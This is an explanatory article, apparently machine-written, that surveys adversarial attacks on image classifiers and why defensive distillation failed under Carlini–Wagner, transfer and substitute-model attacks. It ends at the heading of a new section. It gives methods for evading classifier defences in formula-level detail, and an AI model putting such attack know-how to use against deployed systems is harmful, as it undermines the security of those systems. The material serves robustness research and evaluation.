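# Whether robustness gained by distillation survives AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

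## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and distillation

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Defensive distillation, which dates from 2015, and adversarial distillation, which dates from 2019, use this training in different ways to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples. Papers on both methods reported networks that held up well under attack. A weak attack can make a fragile network look robust, so how much of the reported robustness is real depends on which attacks the papers used.

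### Adversarial examples and threat models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave largely linearly. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, and even a small image has thousands of them. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

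Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The attacker may want any misclassification (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Usually the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, which is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, meaning that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move up or down by at most eight steps.

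A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but may query the model and study its outputs, or build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defender cannot count on keeping a method secret.

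Small pixel changes are a narrow threat model because real attackers have other options. Carlini and colleagues defend its use, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The threat model is also precisely defined, which makes results comparable across papers.

### FGSM and PGD

Most white-box attacks turn the training procedure around. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L, which measures how badly the network classifies an image x with the correct label y. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

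$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction. This would be the best attack if the loss were exactly linear around the image. In deep networks the loss often curves, so a single long step can miss adversarial examples that several shorter steps would reach.

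Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those shorter steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and S the set of permitted changes. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit back to it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and a name such as PGD-20 gives the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

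### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed an adversarial example, so the measured robust accuracy is either equal to the true value or too high.

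One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained shows how far the figure can move while the network stays the same:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD-7, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD-7, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, white-box | 45.8% |

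Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robustness by at least ten points, and PGD-20 may overstate it too. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested a published model from the same work with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

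An attack can fail even when a model is not robust. It may take too few steps, or steps of the wrong size. The defence may also cause gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Certified methods instead prove that no permitted change can alter the classification of a given image. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but according to Croce and colleagues this bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

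### Knowledge distillation

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose three classes have logits of 8, 4 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 20 they are about 40%, 33% and 27%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network predicts the same class, but the distribution is much softer.

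Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used high temperatures to transfer what a large network (the teacher) has learned to a small one (the student). They argued that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes are informative. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one for a carrot. An ordinary label names only the correct class, so it leaves out such similarities. At a temperature of T = 1, the small probabilities are too close to zero to influence training much, and raising the temperature increases their influence. The student is then trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, or soft labels.

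To compare the two sets of probabilities, current papers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. With it, the usual distillation loss is

$$\alpha T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{T}_{\text{student}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(y, p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

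The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's soft labels at temperature T. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss (CE) on the correct label at temperature 1, and α sets the balance between them. The gradients from soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so the training is the same.

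After training, the student runs at temperature 1. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on plain labels and 74 when trained to match a larger network's soft labels at temperature 20. The larger network made 67. These errors are on clean images, and the method does not account for an attacker.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images and FGSM examples equal weight in the loss, and on MNIST the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure shows resistance to FGSM only. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger values of ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness against PGD at all. They set out the goal as a min-max problem:

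$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights, then updates them on the resulting images.

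Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness requires much larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image. This matters for distillation because much of the interest in it comes from people who need robust networks small enough to run on a phone.

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training and the main baseline for distillation methods. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a network's robust error into its error on clean images and the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. In one constructed example, the correct label alternates along a line in stretches of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly makes no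 errors on clean data but fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

The TRADES loss has a term for each part. In its now common form it reads

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(y, f(x)\right) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\right)$$

where f(x) stands for the network's probabilities and β is a weight that Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ. The second term penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and the attacked image. It does not involve the correct label. In effect the network's own clean output serves as a soft label for the attacked image, which already brings TRADES close to distillation.

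Raising the weight β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered this only to 56.43%, but Croce and Hein report 53.08% under AutoAttack, so an attack can run for many steps and still miss adversarial examples that a stronger one finds.

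### Robust overfitting

Longer training seldom hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training it can reduce robustness on test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack throughout training. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robustness on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

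The same training run can therefore yield quite different scores for its best checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights with the highest robust accuracy, and its last. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, the best checkpoint scored 55.9% and the last 49.4%. The published TRADES result relied on an early checkpoint, and plain PGD training did equally well once they stopped it early too. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had reported over PGD training. If researchers pick the best checkpoint by its score on the test images, however, that score is likely to be somewhat too high, because they have used the test set to choose the model. Using a separate validation set to pick the checkpoint avoids this.

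### Two kinds of distillation, and a test for both

Defensive distillation and adversarial distillation have little in common beyond their loss function. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The teacher is an ordinary, non-robust network, the student has the same architecture, and neither trains on adversarial examples, so any protection has to come from the high temperature and the soft labels. Adversarial distillation begins with a teacher that adversarial training has already made robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained a student, usually a smaller network, to match on attacked images the teacher's outputs on clean ones. Their method is adversarial training with the teacher's soft labels in place of the correct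 class, so its students should be robust even if the teacher adds nothing. The claim that needs evidence is that the teacher improves robustness beyond what adversarial training alone provides.

A gain from distillation survives if the distilled model beats a model of the same architecture, trained without a teacher, under the stronger attack as well as the original one. The architecture has to match because larger networks are more robust anyway. The baseline also has to be a good one. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, report the following for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without a teacher:

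| Training method | Clean images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.27% | 42.34% | 40.85% |
| TRADES | 82.70% | 48.81% | 46.46% |

In this setting, a distilled ResNet-18 has to score above 46.46% under AutoAttack. A score of 44% would beat PGD adversarial training but still fall below that of another network trained without a teacher. Lee and Chung apply a similar standard when they sort teachers by whether their students outperform TRADES on average.

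The comparison also requires the same kind of checkpoint for both models. Otherwise, robust overfitting alone could produce an eight-point lead, which is larger than the gap between the two baselines in the table. The comparison should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, since changing β in TRADES can raise one at the expense of the other.

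## 2015–2017: defensive distillation and the attacks that broke it

Most early defences against adversarial examples required a new architecture, slowed training or lowered accuracy on clean images. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation to avoid these drawbacks. It keeps the architecture, adds one extra round of training and does not slow the finished network. The first results were excellent, but in 2016 a slightly modified attack broke the defence.

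### How the method works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax temperature T set well above 1.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its class probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on the same images and these soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student to classify new images.

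Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues expected the student to be smoother than an ordinary network, meaning that a small change to the image would change its output less. Part of their argument was that training on soft labels does less to encourage overconfident predictions about ambiguous images, so the student should generalise better to images near the training data. They supported this with a theorem from learning theory that a learning rule generalises if it minimises the training error and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the result. They argued that soft labels make training stable, but acknowledged that they had not proved that distilled networks generalise better.

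The rest of the argument was about gradients. If p stands for the probabilities and z for the logits, the derivative of the probability of class i with respect to pixel j is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, p_i \left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller. The temperature returns to 1 after training, but they expected the lower sensitivity to remain "encoded in the weights", an intuition they said needed further formal analysis.

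Both arguments have gaps. Ordinary networks generalise well to new clean images but are still easy to attack, so better generalisation does not imply robustness. The gradient argument assumes fixed logits, but training changes the logits, and they can grow until they cancel out the temperature. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues also pointed out that the student's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's outputs exactly, so in theory the student should end up as a copy of the teacher. They attributed the extra robustness they measured in the student to the fact that real training never reaches this optimum.

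### The saliency-map attack

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which largely the same group had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA changes a few pixels a lot, whereas FGSM and PGD change every pixel a little. Its distortion is measured by the number of pixels changed, known as the ℓ0 distance. It is a targeted attack, meaning that it tries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class t.

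At each step, JSMA computes the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel. For a pair of pixels p and q it then adds up

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

α measures how fast the target's score rises when both pixels get brighter, and β measures the combined change in all the other scores. Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, JSMA picks the one with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to full brightness. It repeats this until the network predicts class t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

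The attack works on pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but raises the other scores by 0.1, while another lowers the other scores by 6 but has a target derivative of −0.5. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, because together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

On an undefended MNIST network, JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, roughly the point at which people start to notice something wrong with the digit.

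This original version used derivatives of the logits rather than of the softmax probabilities, because the softmax function produces extreme derivative values. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reports better results without it.

### The reported results

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images they tried to reach all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network, and allowed JSMA to change up to 112 input values. The share of successful attempts fell steeply as the distillation temperature rose:

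| Distillation temperature | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy hardly suffered. At T = 20 it went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection, and on CIFAR-10 it made the attack slightly more successful. This fits the group's explanation, since soft labels at T = 1 contain little information about the wrong classes, but it fits equally well with the possibility that the temperature was disabling the attack. Both explanations also fit a control experiment in which JSMA succeeded 86% of the time after the group replaced the teacher's probabilities with fixed smoothed labels (0.9 for the correct class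 and a small constant for the rest).

They also measured the gradients. Without distillation, the average gradient was larger than 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8. At T = 100, the first number fell to 172 and the second rose to 7,908. They reported that distillation reduced gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and took this as evidence of a smoother network. However, they used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵. Many of the gradients in the lowest group were therefore probably zeros produced by rounding.

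Another measure was the average share of input values that an attacker must change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50. This would measure robustness itself if every possible change could be searched, but that was not feasible, so the figures are based on the changes that JSMA found. A network that only made JSMA miss smaller changes would have scored just as well.

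They also averaged the probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to its prediction, counting wrong predictions as zero. This average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, the network must have been almost certain whenever it was right. The finished network was more confident than before, even though soft labels were supposed to prevent overconfidence.

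Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues said that other attacks, including FGSM, might still work. But they argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because they thought existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and saw no clear way for an attacker to use the knowledge that a network had been trained with distillation.

### Why the attack failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax function divides the logits by T, so the student needs logits about T times larger to produce the same probabilities as an ordinary network. At test time the division stops, but the logits keep their size. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ1 norm (the sum of the logits' absolute values) of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a network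 distilled at T = 100.

A small example shows what this does to the softmax function. Suppose an ordinary network gives four classes the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a distilled network gives them logits 100 times as large:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Distilled logits | 500 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
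| Probabilities | 1 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 10⁻²¹⁷ |

The distilled network's last three probabilities are far too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores them as 0 and the first as exactly 1.

The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and with respect to the logit of another class, with probability q, it is −pq. For class A in the ordinary network, the first expression gives 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.12, which is large enough for an attack to use. In the distilled network, each of these products contains a zero, so all the derivatives are zero. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels are also zero. If JSMA uses probabilities, α and β are therefore 0 for every pair of pixels, and no pair qualifies. The gradient of FGSM's loss with respect to the logits is the difference between the predicted probabilities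 and the correct label, here (1, 0, 0, 0) minus (1, 0, 0, 0). This is zero, so the gradient with respect to the pixels and its sign are also zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

None of this makes the network harder to fool. Dividing every logit by 100 brings back 5, 3, 1 and 0, and class A has the largest logit either way. For any image, the distilled network predicts the same class at T = 1 as at T = 100, so an adversarial example at one temperature is also adversarial at the other. Lowering the temperature after training hides these examples from an attacker who follows the gradient of the probabilities, but it does not remove any. At T = 1, the probabilities barely change over most of the input space but jump abruptly at the boundary between two classes, where the larger logits make the slope steeper, so the network is not smoother either.

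The original version of JSMA uses logits and should have avoided this problem. But according to Carlini and Wagner, the group told them it had switched to softmax probabilities when attacking distilled networks. The published success rates therefore came from a version of the attack that was bound to fail because of the enlarged logits.

Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version of JSMA also fails on distilled networks, but for a different reason: it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. If the least likely class has a logit of −100, raising it to −90 doesn't affect the prediction, but JSMA penalizes a pixel for this as much as for raising a serious competitor's logit by 10. They argued that larger logits make this flaw worse, but that explanation seems incomplete. Multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, which changes neither their signs nor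 the ranking of pixel pairs, so the attack would pick the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must therefore also differ from ordinary ones in their relative sizes.

### Repairing the attack

Carlini and Wagner made JSMA work again with only minor changes. They took derivatives of the softmax probabilities, but divided the logits by T first. They also chose pixels by the difference α − β instead of the product −αβ. These changes let the attack select one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made it hundreds of times faster.

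The change from a product to a difference probably mattered least. Probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose, and β equals −α. The product and the difference therefore rank all qualifying pixels in the same order, by how fast each pixel raises the target's probability. The attack worked again because dividing by T gave it a usable gradient.

The repaired attack made an MNIST network distilled at T = 100 output the chosen class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. JSMA had succeeded 0.45% of the time in the original tests at this temperature. The repaired attack also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was, if anything, easier to fool. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this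 comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

### Attacks built on the logits

The repaired attack was specific to one defence. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went on to develop more general attacks that need no knowledge of the temperature. These attacks look for the smallest change δ that makes the network predict the target class t. Because this condition is hard to optimise directly, the attacks minimise a weighted sum:

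$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is zero or negative once the target's logit is the highest. With κ = 0, the attack stops reducing this term at that point. With a larger κ, it continues until the target's logit exceeds the others by κ, which produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

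This loss does not use the softmax function. In the example above, with B as the target, the gap is 2 for the ordinary network and 200 for the distilled one, but the gradient with respect to the logits is the same for both: 1 for class A and −1 for class B. AutoAttack later included a loss based on the same idea.

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on ordinary networks. Another candidate computed the same gap from probabilities instead of logits. On MNIST with random targets and the same optimiser, the probability version succeeded for 44% of images and the logit version for 100%. Saturated probabilities can therefore weaken an attack even on an undefended network. Cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, always succeeded but needed larger changes, with an average ℓ2 distance of 4.35 against 3.47 for the logit gap. Carlini and Wagner attributed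 this to its gradient, which was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search makes it ignore the size of the change later on, so no single weight suits both stages.

Carlini and Wagner chose c by binary search and started the optimisation from several random points near the image. They expressed the pixels in terms of a new variable that kept their values between 0 and 1. They then rounded each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can hold, so that every reported success was a valid image.

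The formula above gives the ℓ2 attack, which minimises Euclidean distance. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner ran this attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the attack failed with the remaining pixels. The ℓ∞ attack was harder because the norm depends only on the largest change. When gradient descent reduces that change, the change to another pixel becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold in steps.

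All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, with and without distillation. What remained to compare was the size of the changes. The following averages are for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and distillation at T = 100:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
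| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

### Did distillation add any robustness?

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is a reasonable summary for MNIST, where distillation raised the average distance to an adversarial example by about 12% to 25%. But it understates the difference on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 distance rose by about 80% and the ℓ∞ distance by nearly as much.

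The changes were still tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over all of them moves each by less than 3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The average ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6 steps, which is within the usual limit of 8. These figures are for targeted attacks, and an attacker who accepts any wrong class needs smaller changes.

If high temperatures created robustness, the distance an attack needs should grow with the temperature. Carlini and Wagner checked this by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments, but the average distance their ℓ2 attack needed did not change with temperature (correlation −0.05). They did not report the same test for CIFAR-10, where the remaining difference was larger.

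Weng and colleagues (2018) found the same difference on their own networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, using the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack with random targets. Distillation raised the average distance between an image and its adversarial example from 2.005 to 2.240 on MNIST and from 0.372 to 0.624 on CIFAR-10. They also computed the CLEVER score, which estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. The score divides the gap between two class scores by an estimate of the steepest nearby gradient, so enlarging all the class scores by the same factor does not change it. For ℓ2, it rose from 1.227 to 1.340 on MNIST and from 0.146 to 0.307 on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues concluded that distillation makes networks somewhat more resilient.

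Other evidence is mixed. In the same experiments, an iterated version of FGSM needed slightly smaller ℓ∞ changes on the distilled MNIST network (0.238) than on the ordinary one (0.264). *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that distillation can make a model more vulnerable than no defence. The certified bounds in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) suggest a small gain. For a three-layer MNIST network and one set of target classes, the ℓ∞ distance within which no adversarial example can exist was 0.018 without a defence, 0.027 with distillation at T = 100, and 0.147 with adversarial training. These are lower bounds, so part of the difference may reflect how tight the bound is for each network.

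Distillation probably did make the CIFAR-10 networks slightly harder to attack. One possible reason is that soft labels reduced overfitting. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network overfit its training data, reaching 98% accuracy on the training images but only 80% on new ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The gain is far smaller than the drop in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested.

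### FGSM and an unexplained result

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) responded with further evidence for the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They attacked MNIST networks with FGSM, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images without distillation, but on less than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

This adds little evidence of robustness. Like the failed version of JSMA, FGSM relies on the gradient of the softmax output, and the enlarged logits make that gradient vanish. Papernot and McDaniel did not discuss Carlini and Wagner's repaired attack, which had succeeded on 96.4% of images at the same temperature.

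Dividing the logits by T made JSMA work again against distilled networks, but Carlini and Wagner reported that it did not do the same for FGSM, and they wrote that they could not explain why. If vanishing gradients were the whole explanation for the defense's success, FGSM should have worked again too.

Distilled networks seem to resist FGSM only when it takes a single large step. Weng and colleagues found that FGSM with many small steps reached a 100% success rate against them after 250 steps on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, compared with 50 steps for ordinary networks. The gradient may change direction more quickly around images in a distilled network, so that one long step misses adversarial examples that many short steps find, but this is a guess. Either way, resistance to a single step does not make the defence robust, because an attacker can take more steps.

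### Attacks that do not need the network's gradients

An attacker can also attack a distilled network without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so Carlini and Wagner built them on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one. They expected examples with higher confidence to transfer more often, so they varied κ, the minimum margin by which the target class's score must exceed every other class's score.

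They first tested two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network was harder, but the rate still reached 100%, though only at κ = 40.

*EAD* (2017) later reported a somewhat lower rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which peaked at nearly 88% against a distilled MNIST network, also at κ = 40. The paper introduced an attack that adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner method, and this new attack reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. Applied directly to distilled networks, it succeeded every time, at every temperature tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

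Carlini and Wagner recommended this transfer test for all new defences. A defence that blocks gradients completely would stop their direct attacks but might not stop adversarial examples made on another network. They argued that a defence can be robust only if it breaks transferability, since otherwise an attacker can make the examples on an easier network and transfer them.

For this test the attacker needs their own network, which usually requires training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), four of whom had also worked on the original defence, removed this requirement in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker sees only the class that the target network assigns to each submitted image. The attacker collects a small set of images, for example ten of each digit, and uses the target network to label them. They train a substitute network on these labels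 and use its gradients to create new images in the directions where its output changes most. The target network labels these as well, and the process repeats. After a few rounds the substitute's class boundaries resemble the target's, and the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The attack failed when they applied it to the distilled networks directly, but it succeeded at every temperature when they used a substitute network to craft the adversarial examples. The substitute had learned roughly the same class boundaries without being distilled, so its gradients were intact. The researchers called this kind of failure gradient masking.

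The same attack did much worse against a network trained on FGSM examples with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Only 1.31% of the substitute's adversarial examples, also with changes of 0.3, fooled that network. This shows that the substitute attack does not break every defence, so its success against distillation is informative. It does not prove that the FGSM-trained network is robust in general, since training and attack both used FGSM.

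The black-box result is also hard to reconcile with the original explanation of why distillation works. If the student's class boundaries lay further from the images, as robustness requires, adversarial examples made on an undefended substitute should mostly have failed against the student.

### Extended defensive distillation

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the method's inventors, acknowledged that it "can now be evaded" using substitute networks or optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They proposed a new version that keeps little of the original beyond using one network to label data for another.

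The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which avoids the enlarged logits. What the first network passes on is its uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel run each training image through it 20 times with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of neurons on every run. If the logits vary a lot from run to run, the network is unsure about the image. The second network has an additional outlier class for suspicious inputs. Its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, and the more uncertain the first network was, the larger the share of the outlier class:

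$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha u, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha u$$

Here u is the image's uncertainty divided by the highest uncertainty in the training set, and α, which they set to 0.9, controls how much u counts. They also added a term to the training loss meant to help against very small changes to the image. The defence now succeeds if the network either classifies an adversarial example correctly or places it in the outlier class.

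Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST. The defended network classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. An attack related to FGSM fooled the undefended network on 90.8% of images, JSMA on 92.2%, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's on 96.0%. The defended network recognised or rejected a large share of the adversarial examples from the first two attacks when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

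They also checked for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples from other networks, both defended and undefended. The error rates were similar to those under direct attack. The original method would have failed this check badly, since direct FGSM did not fool it but transferred examples did. The result suggests that the new version's gradients were at least usable.

The evidence for the extended version's robustness remains thin. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered a single small network on the easiest of the standard datasets. They applied existing attacks directly and did not design one to exploit how the new method works, although that kind of attack had broken the original. No independent re-test seems to have followed, so it is unclear how much of the robustness would survive a determined attacker.

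## 2017–2019: gradient masking and weak attack settings

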